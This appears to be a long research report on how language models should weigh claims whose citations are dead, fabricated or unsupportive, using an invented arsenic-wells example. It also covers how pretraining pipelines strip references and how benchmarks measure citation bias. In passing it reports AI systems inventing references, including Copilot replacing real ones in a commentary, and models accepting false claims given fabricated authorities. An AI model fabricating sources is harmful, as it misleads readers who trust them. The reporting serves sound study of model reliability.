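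It is even harder for a language model to meet a reductionist's standard, because almost all of its information comes from text that other people wrote. A model can compare documents, but it can't take a water sample from a well. But it can use evidence of how often cited claims in a particular kind of document have turned out to be true. A Bayesian calculation starts from such a rate, and anyone who accepts the rate can do the calculation, whichever theory of testimony they hold.

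### A Bayesian calculation for the wells

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after an observation. Let T mean that the claim is true, F that it is false, and E the observation, such as a dead link. Then:

> P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E)

The same formula with F in place of T gives the probability that the claim is false. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the rule in terms of *odds*, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

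> odds after E = odds before E × P(E given T) / P(E given F)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that 70% of cited claims like the one about the wells are true. The starting odds are then 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. The other percentages in this table are also invented:

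| What the reader finds | Frequency if the claim is true | Frequency if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source supports the claim | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.90 |
| A dead link | 25% | 25% | 1 | 0.70 |
| A fabricated citation | 5% | 30% | 1/6 | 0.28 |
| A non-supporting citation | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | 0.44 |

For the fabricated citation, the odds fall from 2.33 to 2.33/6, or 0.39, and dividing 0.39 by 1.39 gives a probability of 0.28.

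In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cited claims, 700 are true and 300 are false. If 35 of the true claims (5%) and 90 of the false ones (30%) have fabricated citations, then 35 of the 125 claims with fabricated citations are true, or 28%. If 420 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones have supporting sources, then 420 of those 465 claims are true, or about 90%. Even good support leaves some doubt, since laboratories make mistakes.

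The four results, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original 0.70. The website Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, states the principle that the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. A reader who expects to lower their confidence whatever they find has therefore made a mistake. If a working link with good support would raise confidence, at least one other result has to lower it, though it needn't be the dead link.

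Readers often can't tell whether a link is dead or fabricated. In the example, 30% of true claims and 55% of false ones have a link that is one or the other, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.55 and a probability of 0.56 that the claim is true. This falls between the 0.70 for a dead link and the 0.28 for a fabricated one, and is closer to 0.70 because dead links are twice as common as fabrications (250 to 125).

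A search can help separate dead links from fabricated citations. Suppose a web archive has copies of half of the dead pages and none of the fabricated ones. If the reader finds a copy, they can check the claim against it. If they don't, 125 dead links and 125 fabrications remain, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 0.56 to 0.49. Confidence falls a little because the failed search makes fabrication more likely. If the archive had saved almost everything, a failed search would lower confidence much further.

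### Why a dead link changes nothing and a missing citation sometimes does

When a county rebuilds its website, links to its accurate and inaccurate pages break together. The dead link therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader's confidence in the claim stays at 0.70. Reading the source could have raised that confidence to 0.90 if it supported the claim, or lowered it if the citation was bad. The 0.70 already accounts for claims with bad sources, so lowering it because this source *might* have been bad would count that possibility twice.

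The same reasoning applies to absent evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues, by comparing likelihoods, that failing to observe something counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the failure was less likely if the hypothesis were true. Read the Sequences makes a similar point about gaps in the fossil record. If intermediate fossils are rare anyway, not having found one is very weak evidence against two species having a common ancestor.

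Whether a missing citation matters therefore depends on the genre. Suppose scientific reviews give citations for 95% of their true claims and 70% of their false ones. A claim without a citation then has a likelihood ratio of 5% to 30%, or 1/6, the same as for a fabricated citation in the wells example. In text messages, hardly anyone cites anything. Suppose citations are missing from 99% of true claims and 99.5% of false ones. The ratio is then almost exactly 1.

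The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related "no-reason" defeater, which applies when someone realises they have no reason for a belief that needs one. A belief about a measurement of 420 wells needs one, because nobody could arrive at the figure without a survey. But the survey may exist even if this copy of the text doesn't cite it. If a program has deleted every reference, true and false claims have lost their citations equally, so a missing citation is not evidence for or against a claim.

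### How far below 0.70 an undercut claim should fall

A fabricated citation lowers confidence in the wells claim to 0.28, so the claim is now more likely to be false than true. An undercutting defeater can have this effect on a precise claim even without a rebutting one. If nobody had surveyed the wells, 31% would be no more likely than 24% or 40%, and so unlikely to be right. Removing the only reason to believe a precise figure returns confidence to that low starting point. It doesn't suggest that the water is safe, and the true figure could be higher.

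A failed citation should lower confidence in a vague claim less than in a precise one, because the vague claim is more likely to be true without the citation. If arsenic is common in the local rock, for example, it may already be likely that some of the wells exceeded the limit. A model that finds [7] is fabricated should therefore be much less confident that 31% of the wells exceeded the limit than that some did. Rejecting both claims equally would treat the loss of support for a claim as evidence against it.

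Non-supporting citations should also be divided, because the 0.44 in the table combines sources that don't address the claim with sources that contradict it. Suppose that 9% of true claims and 18% of false ones cite a source that doesn't address them, like the nitrate survey, while 1% of true claims and 12% of false ones cite a source that contradicts them. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.54 if the source doesn't address it and 0.16 if the source contradicts it. A contradicting source is a rebutting defeater, and a model should tell the user what the source reports instead.

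### What a fabricated citation implies about the author

An invented reference also makes whoever wrote it less trustworthy. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model of source reliability, a reader updates belief in a statement and trust in its source together. The reader doesn't know whether the source is reliable and always tells the truth, or is unreliable and makes statements at random, regardless of the truth. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this model with a rival.

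Let r be the probability that the author is reliable, h the probability that the statement is true before the reader takes the author's word into account, and a the probability that an unreliable author would make the statement anyway. After the author makes it, the probability that the author is reliable is:

> r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × a)

The numerator is the chance that the author is reliable and the statement is true. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that an unreliable author made the statement at random.

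Here the statement is "this article exists". Suppose that r, the probability that the author is reliable, starts at 0.80, and that a is 0.5, the value that Merdes and colleagues use. After searching several catalogues, the reader puts h, the probability that the article exists, at 0.05. The probability that the author is reliable then falls to 0.04/0.14, or 0.29. If the author makes a separate claim to which the reader would otherwise give a probability of 0.50, the author's word now raises that probability to only 0.64. Before the bad reference, it would have raised it to 0.90.

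In this model, an unreliable author's assertion is not evidence for or against a claim. If the reader has confirmed a claim elsewhere, discovering that its author invented a reference for something else doesn't lower the reader's confidence in it.

In the model, a reliable source never makes mistakes, so one certain falsehood reduces r to zero, which is harsh on careless authors. Erik Olsson's rival model allows any degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. Suppose a reader starts with all degrees equally likely, then checks 50 references and finds 49 real and one fabricated. The author's expected reliability in giving references is then 50/52, or 0.96. That seems fairer to someone who let one bad entry into a long list, and it agrees better with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the rise in unmatched references came mainly from papers with only a few of them. A mostly invented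 reference list would severely lower trust in either model.

In both models, readers lower their trust in a source when it disagrees with what they already believe, so a reader who starts out wrong may come to distrust accurate sources. Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither model solves the problem of establishing trust from testimony alone. Another approach they describe is to compare a source's past statements with known outcomes. Checking references does this, because whether an article exists doesn't depend on the reader's opinion about arsenic. A language model would therefore judge authors more reliably by their references than by whether it agreed with their claims.

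### Objections to the calculation

Links cited for false claims may break more often, because publishers take down pages that contain errors and dubious websites may disappear sooner than government ones. If these links broke twice as often as links cited for true claims, the likelihood ratio would be 1/2, and a dead link would lower the probability of the wells claim to 0.54. The surveys of dead links by Pew and others didn't record whether the claims were true, so they can't show whether this happens, but they do show that many links on reputable sites break too. A ratio near 1 is a sensible default, but a model should adjust it if it learns why a page disappeared. For example, it should doubt the claim more if a county withdrew the report after complaints about the laboratory, but not if the county rebuilt its whole site.

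The starting probability also differs between genres. This table applies the same likelihood ratios to a kind of document in which 30% of cited claims are true, to the original example, and to a kind in which 95% are true:

| What the reader finds | 30% true | 70% true | 95% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source supports the claim | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| A dead link | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| A non-supporting citation | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
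| A fabricated citation | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

A claim with a fabricated citation in the most reliable genre is more likely to be true (0.76) than a claim with a supporting source in the least reliable genre (0.63). No single confidence level is therefore right for every claim with a fabricated citation, so a model needs to learn how much to adjust its initial confidence.

The likelihood ratios can also change depending on whether a person or a language model wrote the citation, particularly if it is fabricated. A person who invents a reference probably has no real source, which is more common when the claim is false. A language model may invent a reference for a true and well-known claim because the user asked for one. Copilot replaced real references in the *PNAS* commentary with invented ones, so a claim with a fabricated citation can still have a real source.

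Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without grounding in the literature. The check found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated. If 70% of the claims in such proposals were true, the false claims could account for at most 30 of those 44.5 percentage points. At least 14.5 points would come from true claims, so at least 32% of the claims with fabricated references would be true.

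The real figure could be much higher. Suppose a model invents references for 40% of its true claims and 50% of its false ones, which gives a similar overall rate. A fabricated reference then lowers the probability only from 0.70 to 0.65. The reference is still worthless, but its fabrication is much weaker evidence against the claim when a language model wrote it from memory than when a person invented it.

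A model may also have evidence for the claim from elsewhere. Suppose it has read an independent survey that is ten times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. If the odds after a fabricated citation are 0.39, the survey raises them to 3.9, a probability of 0.80. The failed citation still lowers confidence in the claim, but the survey outweighs it.

*Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) summarises Scott Sturgeon's argument against Pollock that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with a belief about what the original belief rests on, while a rebutting defeater works by itself. Red lamps don't matter to someone whose belief that the widgets are red comes from having painted them. In the same way, a fabricated [7] shouldn't weaken confidence that came from an independent survey. But a language model often can't tell where its confidence came from. If it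 has seen "31% of 420 sampled wells" on twenty websites that all copied one sentence, the figure will seem familiar, but the twenty copies are no better evidence than one. The model should give much weight to its own knowledge only if it can name or find separate evidence.

Because of these objections, the exact figures can't serve as general targets, but their order is more reliable. A supporting source should raise confidence, a dead link should leave it roughly unchanged, and a source that contradicts the claim should lower it sharply. A fabricated citation should also lower it, by an amount that depends on who invented it and why.

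### What the model should do

Kubsch argues that readers who trust too easily take on a source's errors, while those who doubt everything repeat work the source had already done. Both mistakes can be counted in the wells example, where 535 of the 1,000 claims have a dead, fabricated or non-supporting citation, and 280 of those 535 are true. A model that accepted all 535 would accept 255 false claims, while one that rejected them all would reject 280 true ones. Rejecting them all is *blanket scepticism* about failed citations, and it does worse than accepting them all if both kinds of error are equally bad.

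A better response treats the claim and the citation separately. If the link is dead, the model might write, "The link no longer works, so I couldn't check the figure. That isn't a reason to think it's wrong." If the model found that the cited article didn't exist, it might write, "I found no record of this article, and I wouldn't rely on the 31% figure without another source." In neither case does the model suggest that the wells are clean.

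In this table, the probabilities are those of the invented wells example. They assume that the model has no other evidence about the claim.

| Failure | Probability in the example | Target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | Depends on the genre | Lower confidence only where authors normally cite such claims and nobody has stripped the text |
| Dangling marker | 0.70 | Explain that the reference list is missing, and don't guess what [7] was |
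| Dead link | 0.70 | Report the dead link, keep the same confidence and look for a copy |
| Changed content | 0.70 until an older copy turns up | Don't accuse the author of miscitation on the strength of the new page |
| Paywalled source | 0.70 | State that the source exists but that the model couldn't read it |
| Garbled reference | 0.70 until the model reads the work | Correct the reference, then judge the claim by what the work contains |
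| Dead or fabricated, impossible to tell | 0.56 | Report the failed search and lower confidence moderately, without alleging fabrication |
| Non-supporting citation | 0.44 overall: 0.54 if the source doesn't address the claim, 0.16 if it contradicts it | Describe what the source does contain, and look for other evidence |
| Fabricated citation | 0.28, or higher if a language model probably invented it | Withdraw the citation, stop relying on precise details that depend on it, and check the author's other references |
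| Retracted source | Depends on the reason for retraction | Mention the retraction; lower confidence for unreliable data, but hardly at all for duplicate publication |

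## What web scraping does to citations, and what models learn about sources from the result

The target behaviours in the last table require a model to treat sound and broken citations differently. A model starts learning habits with citations in pretraining, before anyone trains it on these targets. Most pretraining text has passed through programs that remove menus, advertisements and other clutter, and these programs often also damage the citations.

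### From a web page to plain text

Suppose the sentence about the wells appears in an online article. In the page's HTML, the [7] links to an entry at the bottom of the page, and that entry links to the county's survey report. A crawler saves the HTML, and a program called an *extractor* turns it into plain text. The extractor usually keeps the words "survey report" but loses the link's address, because the address is inside an HTML tag.

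Developers tend to choose extractors for reasons unrelated to citations. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) traces several of these choices. The developers of DCLM, an open collection of web text, picked an extractor that was eight times as fast as a rival with the same benchmark quality. Nemotron-CC's developers picked one that gave them 28.6% more high-quality text for their collection. FineWeb's developers left their extractor in its default plain-text mode. Books3, a large collection of e-books, went through a converter that writes out every link with its address by default, and nobody seems to have chosen that deliberately either. Freeburg's paper is about headings, but the same defaults affect links.

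Filtering comes next. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) describes the filters behind C4, about 750 gigabytes of English text from a web crawl of April 2019. C4 kept a line only if it contained at least three words and ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. The wells sentence passes if its author put the [7] before the full stop. Wikipedia puts the marker after the full stop, so a paragraph with a footnote at the end would end in a square bracket, and the filter would drop the whole paragraph unless an earlier step had removed the marker. Early versions of the paper list no such step, but a later revision says the team deleted citation markers such as "[1]" and "[citation needed]".

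The same line filter applies to the reference list, where it can keep an entry that ends in a full stop but removes one that ends in a web address. C4 may therefore contain an article's reference entries without the citation markers that pointed to them. Raffel and colleagues also discarded every page with a curly bracket in it, to keep out program code. BibTeX, a common format for sharing references, uses curly brackets, so this rule would have removed any journal page that displayed a BibTeX entry.

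### Wikipedia without its footnotes or its warnings

Editors put "[1]" after a sentence to cite a source and "[citation needed]" to ask for one. Once a program deletes both markers, the sourced and unsourced sentences look equally well supported.

Corpora built from Wikipedia's own data files can lose the same distinction. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (Škorić and Palma, 2026) describes a pipeline for seven South Slavic languages that starts from the files of 1 April 2026. The pipeline deletes footnotes, which editors write between "ref" tags in the middle of the text, and drops whole sections with headings such as "References" and "External links". It also discards templates, the short codes that Wikipedia expands into standard wording, except those on a short list that includes poems and block quotations. This removes "citation needed" markers and warnings that an article's accuracy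 is in dispute.

Suppose an encyclopedia contains 1,000 statements. Of these, 600 have a footnote, and 90% of those are true. The other 400 have a "citation needed" notice, and 50% of those are true. A model that saw the footnotes and notices could learn to give the first group a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.50. If scraping removes them, the model can only learn that 740 of the 1,000 statements are true, and 0.74 is too low for the first group and much too high for the second. In practice, the model would lose less information than this, because a statement's subject and wording also contain clues to whether it is true.

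Developers of larger models have cleaned Wikipedia similarly. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that they removed hyperlinks, comments and "other formatting boilerplate" from the Wikipedia articles they used to train Meta's first LLaMA models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes processing Wikipedia with WikiExtractor, a standard tool that drops footnotes by default. But Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's main pretraining text, while general web pages make up 76.1%, so how developers process ordinary web pages probably matters much more.

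Wikipedia's references did influence what LLaMA learned in another way. Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random web pages, and used it to discard crawled pages that didn't resemble references. The remaining pages made up 67% of the training text. Wikipedia's citations therefore helped determine which pages the model was trained on, although the training text didn't show which statements cited them. For Olmo 3, the classifier's examples of good text were chatbot conversations and similar material, along with answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, so a page can score well without citing anything.

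### Papers that keep their markers and lose their references

When scientific papers become training data, the citation markers often survive but the reference list doesn't. Many arXiv papers use LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a citation is a command containing a short key, such as "smith2014arsenic". LaTeX looks up the key in the bibliography and prints a marker such as [7]. For LLaMA's training data, Touvron and colleagues deleted the bibliographies of arXiv papers and everything before the first section. They don't mention deleting citation commands, so the keys probably stayed. Without a reference list, "smith2014arsenic" is more useful than [7] because it contains a name, a year and a subject.

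Olmo 3's arXiv papers come indirectly from RedPajama, a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data, so they have probably lost their bibliographies too. The model's main source of science is a newer collection of PDFs, which makes up 13.6% of the mix. This collection replaced peS2o, where Gracia found almost no reference sections. *Olmo 3* describes a step that removes "URL references" from the PDFs. If this includes web addresses in bibliographies, an entry for a journal article would still identify its source, but an entry for a page on the county's website might not.

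*Data Darwinism* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the cleaning instructions for Darwin-Science, a corpus of about 900 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from academic books and papers. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, received each document in pieces of 1,024 characters, with instructions to delete all web addresses and all reference lists, whatever their format, but to preserve citations in the text, such as "(Smith, 2020)" and "[15]". As a result, citations that were sound in the original document point to references that are no longer there. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) includes a cleaning prompt with the same rule for citations in the text.

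Qin and colleagues print an excerpt that runs from the end of one mathematics paper into the beginning of another. The cleaning model deleted the first paper's four references. It kept the markers [DGM], [GV], [GP] and [Pi] in the second paper, but the same rule would delete the reference list they point to. A reader could still trace some of these markers. The phrase "In 1976 Debiard, Gaveau and Mazet [DGM]" gives three surnames and a year, enough for a catalogue search, whereas [GP] gives only two initials.

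Some papers may keep part of their reference list. If the model's output was malformed, the pipeline kept the original piece of text, and a document passed if at least 95% of its pieces were correctly cleaned. Such a paper could have an entry for [7] but none for [15].

Cleaning can also change the claim next to a citation marker. In the same excerpt, scanning errors had reduced parts of several theorems to scattered letters. The cleaned text states that a unique process exists "satisfying the required condition", but no longer gives the condition. Qin and colleagues call this placeholder text and consider it safer than guessing. For 21.5 million papers, they then had a larger model rewrite the text to add explanations, analogies and missing steps of reasoning. They told the model to stay faithful to the original, but an added sentence could still end up next to a citation of a source that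 contains nothing like it. For example, an explanation of why arsenic is poisonous might end with a citation of [7], the survey of wells.

Text extraction can damage the references themselves. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens from PDFs and warns that models that transcribe page images can invent names in ways that are hard to detect. The team used one of these models for scanned documents. Someone who found the wrong author in a citation in such a text might blame the paper's writer for a transcription error.

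Dead links affect the corpus too. Common Crawl, the source of the PDFs, cuts off large files, so the Hugging Face team tried to download 303 million PDFs again. They got 162 million, with much lower success rates for the older crawls. A training corpus can therefore include an article about the wells but not the survey it cites, because the link died before the corpus builders tried to download the survey.

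Galactica, a science model that Meta released in 2022, is an exception. Taylor and colleagues (2022) replaced each citation marker in its training text with the title and first author of the cited work, between symbols marking the start and end of the reference, so that the model could learn which works scientists cite for which statements. When the researchers removed citations from passages in papers, the largest version supplied the right one about 37% of the time. Meta withdrew the public demonstration within days, after users found that it would write convincing but false scientific text. Training on intact references had not made the model reliable. It learned the names of sources, but it still couldn't compare a claim with the source's text at the place where an author cited it.

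| Corpus | What would remain of the wells citation |
|---|---|
| C4 | No marker; perhaps a reference entry, if its line ends in a full stop |
| South Slavic Wikipedia corpora | Nothing, and no "citation needed" notice if an editor had added one |
| LLaMA's arXiv papers | Probably a key such as "smith2014arsenic", without a bibliography |
| Darwin-Science | [7], without a reference list or web address |
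| Galactica | The survey's title and first author, in place of [7] |

### How a model could learn which text to trust

Statements in pretraining data aren't labeled true or false, but information from a reliable document helps a model predict other documents, because those documents tend to agree with it. If reliable documents share a visible feature, the model may learn to absorb more from text with that feature.

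Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random strings of letters as aliases, then fine-tuned a model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers that used them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag matched the answers, so if an alias was defined as Cleopatra, the answers about it were correct for Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag named the wrong person.

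The researchers then trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, all of which were correct, whichever tag they had. When asked about these aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the previously reliable tag. Since nothing in the second stage favoured either tag, the model must have learned in the first stage to make more use of text with the reliable one. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

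A citation marker could work like the reliable tag if cited statements agree with the rest of the corpus more often than uncited ones. The relationship would be much looser than in the experiment, but a similar study suggests that a model can learn from an imperfect signal. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots from two invented news outlets. Examples of the chatbots' behaviour agreed with one outlet more often than with the other. For chatbots without examples, the model mostly followed the more reliable outlet, even when that outlet was right only 75% of the time.

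In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies to measure how much they could memorise. In one test, an eighth of the training text was useful biographies, which the model saw 100 times each. The rest was junk, biographies of so many other people that the model had little chance to learn any of them. The junk reduced the useful knowledge that the model stored by a factor of about 20. Adding a domain name such as wikipedia.org to the start of each useful biography cut that reduction to a factor of about two, even though the model was never told that the domain was a good one.

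That experiment used invented biographies and counted the repeated ones as useful. By that measure, a false story copied by thousands of websites would also be useful. The result shows that a source label can affect how much a model remembers, which is only part of learning which sources to believe.

Source labels also affect training on real web text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 33% less data to match the benchmark results of ordinary training. Meaningless codes in place of the domain names worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from learning which pages come from the same site, and little from the names' reputations.

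Later studies found limits to the method. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) report in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that web addresses sped up training, but quality scores and topic labels had no clear benefit. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages whose structure they controlled. Training with labels helped when a later prompt was long enough for the model to infer the missing label, and could hurt when the prompt was short. A claim with a single citation may be more like the short prompt.

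These experiments varied tags, outlets or labels for whole documents. None of them damaged only the citations and then measured how much the model trusted cited claims. They make it plausible that scraping affects trust, but the effect is still a hypothesis.

### What scraping might teach

The hypothesis is that a model trained on dangling markers learns to treat the marker itself as a mild sign of reliability, and has little chance to learn that some citations are better than others. In the invented wells example, the probability that a cited claim was true ranged from 0.28 to 0.90 depending on its citation, and averaged 0.70. A model that sees the same [7] in every case can learn only that average from the marker. If the corpus contains no markers, the model can't learn even the average difference between cited and uncited claims.

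Some evidence suggests that models respond to small marks in a text. Freeburg tested five models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters and found that deleting a heading made the prose after it harder to predict, but changing only the heading's notation made no difference. If the same is true of citations, it matters whether a corpus keeps its citation markers, but hardly matters whether they look like [7] or (7). The comparison is loose, though, because a heading introduces the text after it, while a citation usually follows the claim it supports.

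One objection is that the training data also contains many intact reference lists, because cleaning is uneven. Models could hardly reproduce so many real titles and authors if cleaning had removed every list. They may learn from the intact lists how references normally look, and perhaps which journals are reliable, even if most scientific papers in the corpus have lost their lists.

A more serious objection is that intact references might not teach a model much about failed citations. The claim and the survey report are in different documents, so a model can detect a mismatch only if it has learned what the report contains and connects that with the citation. Fabricated references were also rare in the published papers that Zhao and colleagues audited. Training data may therefore contain too few of them, and too little evidence that the accompanying claims are false, for a model to learn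 how to respond.

Later training could also teach a model to trust any claim with a number after it, since voters in Miroyan and colleagues' study tended to prefer answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones. If a finished model behaves this way, the cause might be human preferences, scraped text or both. Testing finished models can't separate these causes, because the models differ in too many other ways.

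### A pretraining experiment to test it

Researchers could separate the causes by training otherwise identical models on the same claims with different citations. Qin and colleagues released models that could serve as a starting point. To measure the effect of scientific text, they trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters from scratch on data without scientific content, then continued training them on different mixtures.

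The experiment needs claims whose truth the researchers control. They could invent 20,000 counties, write a survey report on the wells in each, and then write articles that state a figure and cite a report. Supporting, dead, fabricated and non-supporting citations could occur in the same proportions as in the earlier wells example. A dead link would point to a report that the researchers wrote but left out of the corpus, and a fabricated citation would name a report they never wrote. Other documents, such as health notices and later surveys, would agree with the true figures, so the model would predict them better if it learned which articles are accurate. These documents serve the same purpose as the questions and answers in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment.

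The researchers would make six versions of the corpus:

| Version | Markers | References | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Kept | Kept | The effect of undamaged text |
| List deleted | Kept | Deleted | Cleaning like Darwin-Science's |
| All deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Cleaning like that of the South Slavic Wikipedia corpora |
| Shuffled | Kept | Kept, but assigned to the wrong claims | Whether the model learns only what citations look like |
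| Marked | Kept | Replaced by a note that the list is missing | A cheap remedy |
| Attached | Kept | Kept, with the cited passage where the report is available | An expensive remedy |

Reference lists take up space, so the shorter versions would need neutral filler to give every model the same amount of text. The researchers should also treat the real scientific papers in the mixture the same way as the invented articles. Otherwise a model in the "all deleted" group could learn about citations from the real papers. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, and the analysis should compare whole runs, because asking one model thousands of questions can't show whether another run would give the same result.

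After training, the researchers would test the models in two ways. They would give each model claims about new counties with different citations and record the probability it assigns to each claim. They would also train it briefly on more articles, some citing reports from its training data and others citing reports that were not in that data, then ask for the figures without mentioning the articles. If the model recalls more figures from the articles that cite known reports, the earlier training has made it learn more from text with sound citations.

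If the hypothesis is right, the "list deleted" models should give every cited claim a probability near 0.70. The "intact" models should distinguish between claims, ideally giving 0.90 when the cited report supports the claim and 0.44 when it doesn't. They can't distinguish a dead link from a fabricated citation, because the report is missing from the corpus in both cases, so the ideal for either is 0.56. Real models' probabilities would probably be far from these figures, but their order should be the same.

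Other results would count against the hypothesis. If the "shuffled" models behaved like the "intact" ones, the models would have learned only that citations look respectable. If all six versions produced the same level of trust, cleaning would matter little, at least at that size. The researchers could then give every model the same fine-tuning on citations. If any differences disappeared after a few thousand examples, they would be a weak reason to rebuild a corpus.

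A null result from small models would be inconclusive, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found stronger effects in larger ones. The full experiment would also take a lot of compute. Qin and colleagues continued training for 600 billion tokens, and six versions with three seeds each would require 18 runs of that length. A shorter pilot could compare just the "intact", "list deleted" and "shuffled" versions.

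### Keeping references, marking their removal or attaching the source

Developers could stop deleting references. The usual argument for deletion is that lists of names and titles are a poor use of training time. Qin and colleagues call such lists noise and report that the cleaning stage that removed them raised average benchmark scores by 0.38 points. But that stage also repaired equations, rejoined broken sentences and removed page headers, so the effect of deleting references alone is unknown. The benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, and a model could do well on them without learning anything about sources.

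Keeping the reference lists might make a model better at inventing plausible references, because it has read millions of real ones. In Galactica, Taylor and colleagues tried identifying cited works by title and by arbitrary code. They found that titles gave more accurate predictions, but that small models were prone to making them up.

Marking the removal of a reference list takes less work. A cleaning program could replace the list with one sentence stating, for example, that the original had 38 references and that this copy omits them. A model trained on the cleaned text could then learn that a dangling [7] probably pointed to a source in the original. The program would need the whole document at once, because a cleaning model that processes 1,024 characters at a time can't count the references or match them with their markers. It should also leave equation numbers alone, since they can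 look like citations.

Developers could keep the deleted material in a separate file. Freeburg does this with headings, recording each deleted line so that anyone can restore the original. The same method would let developers produce training text with or without references from one extraction. To recover material missing from existing corpora, developers would have to return to the original pages, if these still exist. Freeburg points out that changing how often a document appears in training can't restore what an extractor has destroyed.

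The most ambitious remedy is to attach the source itself. Qin and colleagues define a processing level at which a program would find the works a document cites and add the relevant material, but they built only up to the level below it. For the wells sentence, the program would insert the table from the survey report next to [7]. The model could then train on the claim and its evidence together, which neither Galactica's titles nor an ordinary reference list allows. The program would have to select how much of each source to include, and Qin and colleagues warn that the added text could greatly expand the corpus. It could also attach the wrong passage and so turn a sound citation into a non-supporting one.

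A related approach teaches a model to remember where it read something. Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, added an identifier to each document in a set of invented biographies. They continued pretraining a small model on these documents, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and give the identifier of the document that contained the answer. The model learned to do this with little loss in its general ability to predict text, but only if the researchers also trained it on rearranged versions of the documents. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the idea to real documents. They generated extra training text that restated each fact in different ways and linked it to its source, both from title to fact and from fact to title. This produced more accurate citations than adding the title to each document.

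A model trained this way could name the article where it read about the wells, which would help it know where its confidence came from. But if the article's reference list was missing, the model still couldn't name the survey behind the figure. Identifiers record only which document the model read, so a developer who also wants the model to learn what that document relied on has to keep its references or attach the sources.

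## Measuring how models treat claims with bad citations

Developers can measure how a trained model treats citations without knowing what it learned from its training text. They show the model the same claim several times and change only the citation. For example, three prompts could state that 31% of 420 sampled wells exceeded the arsenic limit. The first would cite nothing, the second would cite a real article, and the third would cite an article that doesn't exist. Any consistent difference in the answers then comes from the citation.

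The test also needs both true claims and false ones, such as the same sentence with 13% in place of 31%. If every claim is false, a model can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### Real and fabricated citations on the same claims

FalseCite, a dataset of about 82,000 false claims, has that weakness. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) gave three older models each claim with and without an invented attribution, such as "Experts at The Lancet Medical Journal claim that". GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose from 24% to 64% with a randomly chosen attribution, and to 61% with one that suited the subject. The other two models, both smaller, also made more errors. GPT-4.1 marked the answers leniently. For example, it approved a statement that the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, play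 only in California, on the grounds that their home games are there.

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested true claims as well as false ones. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, uses 110,282 statements about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, about half of them true. Each statement appears with a real citation and with a fabricated one, making 220,564 prompts, and again without a citation for comparison. Each citation gives an author, a publication and a year, in one of 40 phrasings. Three small models answered the full set, and four others answered a sample of 15,000 prompts. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct label for each claim and marked each answer as hallucinated or not.

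These are the error rates from the sample:

| Model | False claim, no citation | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 20.8% | 43.8% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 21.5% | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21.0% | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
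| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 12.5% | 22.7% |

Fabricated citations made all seven models 3 to 22 percentage points worse on true claims, but real citations also made six of them worse. GPT-5.4 mini's error rate on true claims rose by 15.6 points with a real citation and 19.6 with a fabricated one, so most of the increase came from having a citation at all.

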